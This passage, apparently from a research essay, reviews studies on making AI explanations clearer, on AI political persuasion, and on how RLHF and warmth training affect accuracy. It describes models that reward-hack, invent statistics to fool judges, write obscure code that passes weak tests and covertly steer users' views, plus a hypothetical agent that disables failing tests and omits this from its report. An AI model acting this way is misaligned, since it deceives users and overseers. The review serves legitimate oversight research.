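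The researchers then trained an open model, Qwen 3.6, in several ways to write hints. They rewarded one version when its own verdict was correct and another when its hints matched what people said they preferred. In a randomised trial with 1,277 people, neither version helped readers much, and readers scored no higher than about 55% with either.

The method that worked started from about 21,000 real decisions. From these the researchers trained a small program to predict how a reader would choose after seeing a given post $x$ and explanation $e$. They then rewarded the model according to the predicted chance that the reader would choose the correct answer $y$:

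$$r = \log P(\text{reader chooses } y \mid x, e).$$

The logarithm penalizes explanations especially heavily when they are likely to mislead. Readers who saw the resulting hints were right 63.8% of the time, compared with 50.2% for readers who saw only the post. On a second task, guessing an American politician's party from a speech, the method raised accuracy from 50.7% to 61.7%.

The training ran on four graphics processors and used decisions from unpaid volunteers, so special effort need not be expensive. But it did require human readers. A language model playing the reader chose correctly 76.4% of the time with the same kind of hints that had left people near chance, probably because it could already recognise the posts. When the training used the model's decisions instead of people's, human readers chose correctly only 55.2% of the time. Bean and colleagues similarly found that simulated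 patients did better than real participants and predicted their results poorly.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the success. The trained model's hints pointed towards signs of AI writing in 81% of the AI-written posts, compared with under 40% for every other method, so readers may have followed the hints without learning to judge for themselves. Nobody tested them afterwards without hints, as KITE would have done. The reward also depended on knowing the correct answer to every training example. People often lack that answer in scalable oversight, and a developer who scored explanations against a wrong answer would train the model to mislead.

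Evidence from comparing models is mixed. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, the more accurate of 12 open models tended to write reasoning that was slightly less useful to weaker models trying to finish the problem (a correlation of −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B ranked first in accuracy and eleventh in usefulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third in accuracy and first in usefulness. The readers were small language models, so this result does not overturn KITE's positive correlation for people.

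Capability may not be enough, partly because experts forget what it is like not to know. The Decoder's *The "curse of knowledge" means smarter AI models don't understand* describes a study in which more than 20 models estimated how hard exam questions would be for people. More capable models were no better at this. A model that cannot tell where readers will struggle will explain the wrong things, however well it understands the subject.

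The objection is therefore true only roughly and on average. A funder can reasonably expect later models to pass on more knowledge than earlier ones, but cannot assume that any given strong model will, as Claude Fable 5's users also found. The evidence more clearly supports testing each model with real readers than a large training programme.

### Whether articulacy can go beyond human level

The other objection is that articulacy may not scale to a superhuman level. This could happen because the writer reaches the limit of its skill or because the reader has no more time, memory or background knowledge to give. A simple model separates the two. Suppose an explanation has $L$ words, and the reader gets through $r$ words a minute and has to learn $k$ unfamiliar ideas at $m$ minutes each. The reader then needs

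$$t = \frac{L}{r} + km$$

minutes. At 200 words a minute, a 600-word report with four new ideas at five minutes each takes 23 minutes. A better writer might need only 300 words and two of the ideas, which cuts the time to 11.5 minutes. But if the decision really depends on both ideas, shortening the text further cannot bring the total below ten. Only faster teaching, or a reader who already knows the ideas, can do that.

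As writers, models do not seem to be limited to human level. Experts are often poor at explaining how they do their work, and in one experiment a model explained it better than experts had. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o worked out a set of steps from examples of how expert maths teachers answered pupils' mistakes. Novice tutors who received these steps came closer to the experts' standard than novices who received steps that earlier researchers had drawn from interviews with experts. The task was narrow, and GPT-4o also scored the replies, although experienced tutors rated a sample as a check.

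Conveying something that no human knows is harder. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play better than any person, and had four of the world's top grandmasters study positions that illustrated them. All four improved on their earlier performance. This shows that people can learn from a superhuman system, but these four had about as much background knowledge as any human could, and they learned from example positions rather than explanations in words. The researchers had also kept only concepts that they could teach to another AI system, so the result does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge humans would be unable to learn.

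Mathematics offers a harder case. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. The proof was about 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a psychiatrist's history of how mathematicians accept proofs, recounts that Lean's community certified it within a day, before anyone had written the argument out for human readers. At one line a minute, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 145 years to read the Lean proof.

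Much of that length came from how the proof was written. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later guessed that most of it was unnecessary and wrote, "I figured I can't produce anything readable anyway". Within five days, a rewrite had cut the proof to about 76,000 lines of code, which the same reader could finish in eight months. That is still a long time, and someone could read every line without understanding the proof. An early guide for human readers was 265 pages long and did not prove thirteen of the statements it relied on.

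In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) writes that AI-written proofs often dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the new idea, though he expects this to improve. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) adds that AI systems tend to rebuild an argument from basic facts where a mathematician would cite a known result, which may make their proofs longer and less intuitive. But Tao thinks mathematicians will still need time to digest a proof and connect it to their own work, which better writing can encourage but not replace. He also warns that a proof can be too polished. Awkward passages in a human proof show readers where the difficulty lies, and a proof without them may be "easy to read and hard to learn from".

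Forgetting also limits what people gain from a model, though the way they use it affects how much they retain. In one trial that Fan reviews, people who had studied with unrestricted access to a chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than people who had studied in the usual way. In another, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores, and most of the gain remained after a week. The people who kept their gains had mostly asked the assistant to explain concepts rather than to write text for them.

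Background knowledge is the limit a model has the best chance of raising. *Position* (Ayonrinde, 2025) proposes that AI systems teach people new concepts before explaining what goes on inside a model. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) similarly expresses the hope that models can teach people enough to keep up with superhuman ideas. Such lessons could help an auditor who spends years on the same kind of system, but they would be of little use to a manager who has ten minutes to approve one change.

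Teaching also doesn't reduce the amount of work to review, and a reviewer who understands every report perfectly can still receive too many. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists limited attention and throughput among five bottlenecks in human supervision, along with the difficulty of checking work beyond one's expertise. These limits are mainly a reason not to try to build superhuman explainers. Shu and colleagues' readers gained more than 13 percentage points from a few lines of better-chosen hints, so at least on that task, readers were still some way from their limits.

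## Experiments on AI political persuasion and accuracy

Shu and colleagues rewarded a model for explanations likely to lead readers to the correct answer. A developer could instead reward a model for persuading readers of an assigned opinion. If the two kinds of training teach much the same skill, spending money on clearer reports may also produce models that can talk people into false beliefs. This worry underlies the objection that making models more articulate is a step towards superhuman persuasion.

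In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained models to persuade and measured how this affected their accuracy. Their three experiments collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults, each of whom discussed politics with one or more of 19 language models.

### How the researchers measured persuasion

Participants first rated their agreement with statements about a political issue on a scale from 0 to 100. The model had instructions to win them over to an assigned position, one of 707 on subjects such as housing, immigration and health care. The conversation ran for two to ten turns and lasted nine minutes on average. Participants then rated the same statements again, as did a control group who had not had a persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is

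$$\text{effect} = \bar{Y}_{\text{conversation}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}},$$

where $\bar{Y}$ is a group's average final rating, adjusted for where its members started. If people end at 59 after the conversation and the control group ends at 50, the effect is nine points. The average across all the models and methods was 9.4.

To measure accuracy, the researchers had GPT-4o pick out every checkable claim the models made, 466,769 in all. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 to 100, and 81% scored above 50, the threshold for counting as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers scored 198 of the messages for accuracy, and their scores correlated closely with GPT-4o's (0.84). GPT-4o no doubt misjudged many individual claims, but those errors matter less when comparing groups of conversations.

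### What made the models more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two forms of post-training. One was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, here about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The other used a reward model, which learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift a participant's opinion. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, $a_1$ to $a_k$, and the participant saw only the one with the highest prediction:

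$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in \{a_1, \dots, a_k\}} \hat{\Delta}(h, a).$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far and $\hat{\Delta}$ is the predicted shift towards the assigned position. The formula does not depend on whether the reply is true.

Imitation hardly changed persuasiveness. Choosing replies with the reward model added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of two open Llama models. This made the smaller model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so even a group with little computing power could build a strong persuader. The same method added only 0.6 points to the effect of commercial models, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

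AI companies' post-training could affect persuasiveness more than training compute or personalization does. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers believe the two are the same size. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. Giving the model personal details about the participant, such as age, party and stated reasons, added 0.4 points.

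The researchers also compared eight sets of instructions. The most successful told the model to present plenty of facts and evidence. Its effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the participant's moral values, or drawing out their views before arguing, worked less well than the simple instruction.

### The fall in accuracy

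The table sets each gain in persuasion beside the change in the share of claims rated accurate. Both are in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---:|---:|
| Choosing replies with the reward model (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older | +3.5 | −12.5 |
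| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 (all models) | −16 (newer GPT-4o) |

The instruction to use facts also lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy, by 14 points in one experiment and 10 in another. The models evidently made more factual claims than they could get right.

When the researchers picked the combinations of model, instruction and training that should persuade best, the effect rose to 15.9 points, and to 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. In these cases the models made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%. Participants therefore heard roughly seven false claims per conversation instead of one, and about sixteen true claims instead of five.

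Among open models given the same conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy therefore seems to come from particular ways of making a model persuasive, and a critic of articulacy training needs to show that it would make models persuasive in one of those ways.

### Persuasion by volume

Hackenburg and colleagues think the models persuaded people largely by packing conversations with information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion when they compared the eight instructions. Across all the conditions they tested, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasive effect, and 75% among the commercial models.

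The false claims may have been only a by-product of this. The researchers told one Llama model to use fabricated information, and its claims became no more persuasive, though this test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. False claims also did not predict extra persuasion in any of the three experiments once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Nothing in the study suggests that a model has to lie to persuade.

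The importance of volume may also depend on the model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and reused the instruction to present facts. In the first experiment, the instruction made little difference to three of the four models and reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17 points to 13. The study used a different scale, the share of people who took the model's side, but the drop for GPT-4.1 conflicts with a simple rule that more facts persuade better.

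Neither truth nor falsehood seems to make AI much more persuasive. In one experiment reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human persuaders did significantly better when they argued for the true answer to a question, but AI persuaders did not. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that people are no less susceptible to AI that misleads them than to AI that informs them.

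Costello and colleagues also found that telling the model to provide only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to talk people into conspiracy theories. This supports a central assumption of the articulacy proposal, that developers can work on truthfulness separately from communication skill. But the remedy works only if the person writing the instructions wants the model to be accurate and the model complies.

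### A contest with expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with people who had a record of changing minds. In four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. The debaters among the experts included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

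In the three experiments on political attitudes, AI beat every group:

| Human persuaders | AI's lead in points |
|---|---:|
| Ordinary members of the public | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. It did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

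The AI lost its lead and only tied with the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally sent 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

AI already persuades better than human experts in text, and it got there without unusually clear writing, so refusing to fund articulacy would not prevent this. But the AI's advantage came from writing more. Word for word, it was about as persuasive as a coached debater, which leaves room for improvement, and articulacy training would try to teach it to get more across in fifty words. A critic can therefore argue that the training would let AI out-persuade people even when its messages are short, the one condition under which people still keep up.

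The participants were also poor judges of accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up. People's sense of having learned a lot was linked as strongly to false claims as to accurate ones. This matters for articulacy because asking readers how much they learned is an obvious way to score an explanation, and a developer who trained on those scores would reward false claims along with accurate ones.

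In the last experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral conversation, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect wore off. In a follow-up survey a median of ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. This fading is reassuring about elections that are months away, but less so about oversight, because a manager can approve a faulty program the same afternoon, before the effect has faded.

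### A chatbot that argued covertly for eight weeks

Participants in both Hackenburg studies were paid to talk about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant similar to popular commercial ones and recruited registered voters in three American states. After the voters had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups.

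One group kept the ordinary assistant. Another got a version secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The third group used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views vary), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert argument would have shifted the vote by one percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

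The covert chatbot rarely found an opening. It brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw a mention. That was after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Rarity was not the whole explanation, though. Assignment to the covert version raised the share of people who met its argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives an estimate for the people it reached:

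$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07,$$

still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark is probably just weak persuasion. The sentences that mentioned basic income came to about 54 words per covert conversation, against 212 in the open one.

Although this effort was restrained, users rated the covert version as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues add that covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so outside auditors could find it by comparing answers to the same questions over time.

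The experiment is good evidence that a company could not quietly turn millions of users towards its politics by changing a chatbot's instructions. However, the researchers did not train the model to persuade, and a company that did might achieve more. The result is also less reassuring about agents' reports than about everyday chat, because an agent's supervisor asks it to discuss its own work, so it doesn't have to wait for an opening. In this respect, reading a report is more like the open conversation than the eight weeks of passing remarks.

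The supervisor does have one advantage over the voter. If an agent claims that sixty tests passed, anyone with access to the record of its work can check, whereas arguments about basic income can seldom be settled as definitively.

### From changing minds to being understood

None of these experiments included a model trained for clarity. The training rewarded predicted changes of opinion, whereas a test of articulacy like Jiang and colleagues' rewards answering the reader's questions. An agent could pass the articulacy test by writing, "Two tests fail, so do not send invoices." That report discourages the manager from approving the agent's work, so it would score poorly if the agent were rewarded for persuading the manager to approve.

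The importance of volume also suggests that articulacy training might make models less persuasive in some settings. People who complain about agents' writing usually want shorter reports, and a shorter report has room for fewer claims. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites earlier research finding that telling a model to write less can make its text less persuasive. The slowed-down AI in the contest with experts lost 4.2 points, but it wrote more slowly as well as more briefly, so brevity may not explain the whole loss.

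But short texts can still persuade. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a single 200-word message, about the length of many agents' reports, instead of holding a conversation. The message shifted opinion by six to seven points, roughly two thirds as much as a conversation with the same model did.

A short report can also mislead through what it omits. Suppose the agent that made the invoice program faster and switched off two failing tests reports only that the program now takes twelve minutes instead of forty. A fact-checker scoring each claim would give the report full marks, but the manager would still send out invoices with faulty refunds. The accuracy figures from the persuasion experiments don't measure such omissions, because they cover only what a model asserted. Training for brevity could therefore raise reports' measured accuracy while making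 them less truthful.

A commenter on *Superhuman Articulacy as an LLM Safety Target* raised the concern that clear falsehoods can pass a test of clarity. The participants who could not tell true claims from false ones also support this concern. The commenter thinks it matters most when the truth is unwelcome, because whichever version "goes down easier" will then score better. A similar concern applies to training on human approval in general. Checking each report for errors and omissions against the record of the work, as Jiang and colleagues did, would address much of this concern.

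Critics' best evidence comes from the two versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI's post-training, not the researchers', made the newer version more persuasive and less accurate, and nothing in the study suggests that OpenAI was trying to make it politically persuasive. Communication skill would reach the public through the same kind of commercial post-training, in which a developer adjusts many qualities at once and may not notice which ones get worse. The evidence is limited because every model in the comparison was instructed to persuade. The newer version might have been just as accurate as the older one when reporting on its own work.

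Supporters can reply that accuracy improved or held up whenever the training or instructions favoured it. Training the Llama models to imitate good conversations made them more accurate without making them less persuasive, and a plain instruction to be accurate made a model much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. They can add that people also need to be persuaded of true things. For example, a safety team that finds a serious fault in a model has to convince managers who would rather release it, and a clear account of the evidence would help.

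On balance, the experiments do not show that clearer communication reduces honesty, but they do show that a reward based only on readers' reactions does not protect accuracy. This is a reason to score every articulacy benchmark for accuracy and omissions as well. Such scoring seems to be enough for a modest evaluation of agents' reports, but it is less adequate for a programme to build superhuman explainers, which would need deep knowledge of how readers form beliefs.

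Such a programme could at least find out which skill it was buying. Researchers would ask the model to explain some true conclusions and some false ones, and measure how much readers' confidence in each rises. If $g_T$ is the average rise for true conclusions and $g_F$ the average rise for false ones, the difference

$$D = g_T - g_F$$

shows how far the explanations help readers tell the two apart. Suppose that before training the rises are 12 points and 8, so $D$ is 4. If they become 20 and 8 after training, $D$ is 12, and readers have become better judges. If they become 20 and 16, $D$ is still 4, and the programme has produced a more persuasive model whose readers are no better at telling true conclusions from false ones.

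## Two training experiments on pleasing readers and being right

In the persuasion experiments, somebody had told or trained the models to persuade. A company that trains its models to write clear reports would not have that aim, but it might still produce a misleading model. Critics of articulacy training can point to two well-known studies in which training made models more agreeable to people without making them more accurate. In one, researchers rewarded models for answers that people were likely to approve, and in the other, they taught models a friendlier tone. Later work has cast doubt on both studies and clarified when the danger is real.

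### Rewarding answers that people approve

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model right more often or only makes it seem right. The paper appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025.

The study distinguishes three scores for an answer. $R^*$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. $R^{\text{human}}$ is 1 if a person with limited time thinks it is correct. $R^{\text{train}}$ is the automatic score that the model is trained to raise. Developers hope that a model which learns to raise $R^{\text{train}}$ will also raise $R^*$. Raising $R^{\text{train}}$ without raising $R^*$ is called *reward hacking*. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that does this would also fool people.

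One task used questions about long passages, averaging about 5,000 tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads). The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The judges were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could consult the passage, had three minutes to decide, and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

In the other task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. The program counted as correct if it passed every test for that problem, with an average of 34 tests per problem. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program, and they could run it on their own tests.

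For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments like these, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. For the programming task, they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests before deciding.

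The main result is the share of wrong answers that judges accepted as right:

$$\text{false positive rate} = P(R^{\text{human}} = 1 \mid R^* = 0).$$

The researchers calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so that the comparison was fair.

| Task and training reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reading, reward model from verdicts on arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
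| Reading, reward model from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

Judges' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 points after the training, although the models were hardly more often correct. The judges were still careful. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the training, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

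Before RLHF, the reading model's errors were often easy to spot. It might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, or quote something irrelevant. Afterwards it argued consistently and made up more convincing evidence. In one case it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented statistics, and the judge wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." Critics of articulacy training fear this result because a muddled argument for a wrong answer at least warns the reader, and training can remove that warning without correcting the answer.

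The programs misled people in nearly the opposite way, by becoming harder to read. Their logic was more tangled, and they had fewer of the small, named parts that let a reader check one step at a time. Judges who could not find the fault by reading relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear layout made the fault easy to find. In this half of the study, clearer writing would have helped the judges, as supporters of articulacy would expect.

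Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on $R^*$. Accuracy rose, and when the models were wrong, they misled people far less often. But the training did not reward good explanations, and the models did not learn to give them. Their arguments on the reading task were generally unconvincing, and judges often answered that they were unsure.

### Faults in the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work but ended up disputing it. They posted their paper, *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, in December 2025 and presented it at ICLR in 2026.

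At first they reproduced the pattern from the reading task, with the reward rising during training while accuracy fell slightly. Then they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the published starting model, before any RLHF, chose B in 88.5% of cases. They went through the code to find out why.

In the code, the reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story. It could therefore score an argument on whether it sounded right, but not on whether the story supported it.

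The model in training saw little of the story either, because the code cut its input to about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average passage. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the cut stories with the full ones, and it judged that about 86 to 88% of the cut stories lacked the information needed to answer. The model in training therefore usually had to guess, and could then earn more reward only by defending its guess well.

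A judge that sees the story $s$ can give an argument $a$ about a question $q$ a score $r(q, a, s)$, which falls when the story contradicts the argument. If the story is hidden, the judge can only give $r(q, a)$, which is the same whether the argument is faithful to the story or invented.

Suppose that in the reward model's training examples, arguments with a quotation were right 70% of the time and arguments without one were right 50% of the time. A reward model that cannot check quotations will learn to give scores of roughly 0.7 and 0.5. The model in training then gains about 0.2 by adding any quotation, even one it has made up, so it learns to add one every time. Wrong arguments soon include quotations as often as right ones, so readers can no longer use the presence of a quotation to judge whether an argument is right.

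Chandna and colleagues corrected these faults and trained again. They now gave both models the full story, which required a newer model, Llama 3.1, because the text was too long for Llama 2. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer, and gave the reward model new instructions that separated quotations that matched the story word for word from those that did not. Accuracy rose from about 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

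Their instructions also told the model to argue clearly and persuasively. A model that practised this became much more accurate when its judge could consult the story. This is encouraging for supporters of training AI to communicate well, although no person judged the arguments and the model was trained this way only once.

In a further test, Chandna and colleagues removed the full story again but kept the newer model and the new instructions. Accuracy ended up little better than chance, so the missing story does explain why the original model failed to learn the right answers. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the new instructions had been enough to prevent that decline. The test therefore does not support the critique's claim that the reward hacking was due entirely to the missing information.

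The critique also leaves much of the original study untested. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how many wrong answers people would accept from the corrected model. They reran only the version with the Chatbot Arena reward model. The 24.1-point figure comes from the other version, though the story was missing there too. One training run used eight expensive graphics processors for about three days, which partly explains why they did not test more.

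They did not rerun the programming task either. They found that the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the model to write dense code. But they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, so the rise of 18.3 points is more reliable than the figures for reading.

### The original researchers' reply

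In its reply, the original team addressed whether it had in effect set out to produce a misleading model and whether the experiment was realistic.

The researchers describe their study as a "model organism", a model that researchers give a known flaw to study its effects. The flaws in the reward were therefore part of the design. Some were artificial, and others came from real people's imperfect preferences. The researchers say they did not intend the model to deceive people, and never instructed it to, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. In their view, an exploitable reward does not make the resulting misbehaviour intentional, since models of human preference and automatic scores for summaries can also be exploited.

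They also think the flaws they built in were different enough from the behaviour they observed to call the results unintended. The reading judge lacked information, and the model learned to fool people with selected evidence and persuasive arguments. The programming reward imitated people who have little time to write tests, and the model learned to write obscure programs that passed the tests people wrote. They accept, though, that intention is a matter of degree and that others may set the threshold differently.

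On realism, they reply that popular training software commonly cuts long texts short. Leading companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic may have the computing power to avoid this, but many others may not. They hid the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article against every answer. They say they did not mean to put the judge at an unfair disadvantage, and that earlier research on scalable oversight also gave judges less information than the model had. They also suggest studying how details such as shortened texts affect whether a model later deceives people.

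The reply is convincing about the judge, because a manager who reads an agent's report without opening the record of its work is in much the same position as a judge without the story. It is less convincing about the model. The reading model usually had no way of knowing the true answer, whereas an agent that has switched off two failing tests knows what it did and can be honest or dishonest about it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a model that knows the true answer would hide it.

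The paper also called its method "a standard RLHF pipeline", and readers had no good way to tell that it wasn't. An appendix leaves the story out of its list of what the reward model received, but it also leaves the story out of the other model's input, so the omission looks like an abbreviation.

### What the grader can check

Given the critique, the reading experiment is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but it still supports the narrower claim that training pushes a model towards plausible falsehoods when its judge cannot check the facts. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that rewarding human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial products that learned from users' feedback.

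*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes the same problem with a language model as the judge. The judge answered questions about each solution, such as whether it was correct, without knowing the right answer. At first the model in training solved more problems. With further training, its accuracy collapsed while its reward continued to rise, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge would approve. Its written reasoning became formulaic and disconnected from the problem. Giving the judge the correct answers to 10% of the problems, or even just 1%, prevented the collapse.

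A developer may therefore not have to verify every report an agent writes in training. But the problems in that experiment had definite answers, and a spot check may miss omissions in a report on a week's work.

Articulacy training needs graders who know less about the agent's work than most graders do now. According to the articulacy post, graders never notice a missing explanation because they have read everything the agent did. A grader without the record of the work will notice that it doesn't know what "RF pair" means, but it will also give full marks to the report that falsely says the invoice program passes all sixty tests.

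The solution is to use two graders with different information, as Jiang and colleagues did when they measured the usefulness and the accuracy of replies separately. If $m$ is the message and $w$ the record of the work, a developer could set

$$r(m, w) = \text{clarity}(m) \times \text{accuracy}(m, w),$$

with both scores between 0 and 1. On clarity alone, the false invoice report might get 1.0, the cryptic but true one 0.2 and the clear, honest one 0.9, so the training would favour the false report. If the accuracy scores are 0, 1 and 1, the products are 0, 0.2 and 0.9, and the honest report wins. Multiplying the scores means that no amount of clarity can make up for a report that is entirely false.

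The accuracy grader would cost more than the clarity grader. Judging clarity takes a few minutes because the grader needs only the message. Judging accuracy requires a person or another model to go through hours of an agent's work and notice what the message leaves out. A company that wants readable reports quickly will be tempted to train only for clarity, which is the cheapest option and the most likely to produce fluent false reports. Critics have a good case against funding that kind of training, but a much weaker one against a programme that spends most of its money on checking accuracy.

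### Training models to sound warmer

The other study did not use a judge during training. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) asked whether a change of tone alone can make a model less accurate. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 under a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. Sycophancy means agreeing with users' beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong.

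The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o rewrite each of the 3,667 replies as if it came from the user's closest and most supportive friend, with instructions to leave every fact unchanged. They checked a sample of 50 rewrites. Then they trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies: two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o itself.

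The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests. Their error rates rose by 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, 8.4 on common misconceptions and 8.6 on medical questions. The original error rates were between 4% and 35%, and the average rise was 7.4 points. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above this average. According to a summary from the Oxford Internet Institute, where the researchers work, most models reject the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack, but a warm model might say it is "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

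The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when users said they were sad, and to 11 points when they stated a false belief along with the question. It shrank to 5.2 points when they expressed admiration for the model.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran further tests to find out whether warmth was responsible for the rise in errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on one test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

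In the most informative test, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the same replies in a cold tone (concise, direct and emotionally neutral) and trained models on those. The preprint did this with two models, and the published version added GPT-4o. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, and were always lower than the warm models'. If training on these conversations damaged accuracy regardless of tone, the cold models should have got worse too.

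Instructing models to be warm, without training them, also increased errors, but by a smaller amount and less consistently. Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every way of making a model warm would have this effect. They suggest developers could reward warmth and accuracy together, or train on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists.

### A later test with a neutral tone

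In an October 2026 follow-up, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues dispute the explanation. They argue that the original study lacked an important control, a model trained on the same conversations with no change of tone. They assembled a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same public source and trained two versions of each model, one on the original replies and one on warm rewrites. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on three of the subjects that Ibrahim and colleagues also tested.

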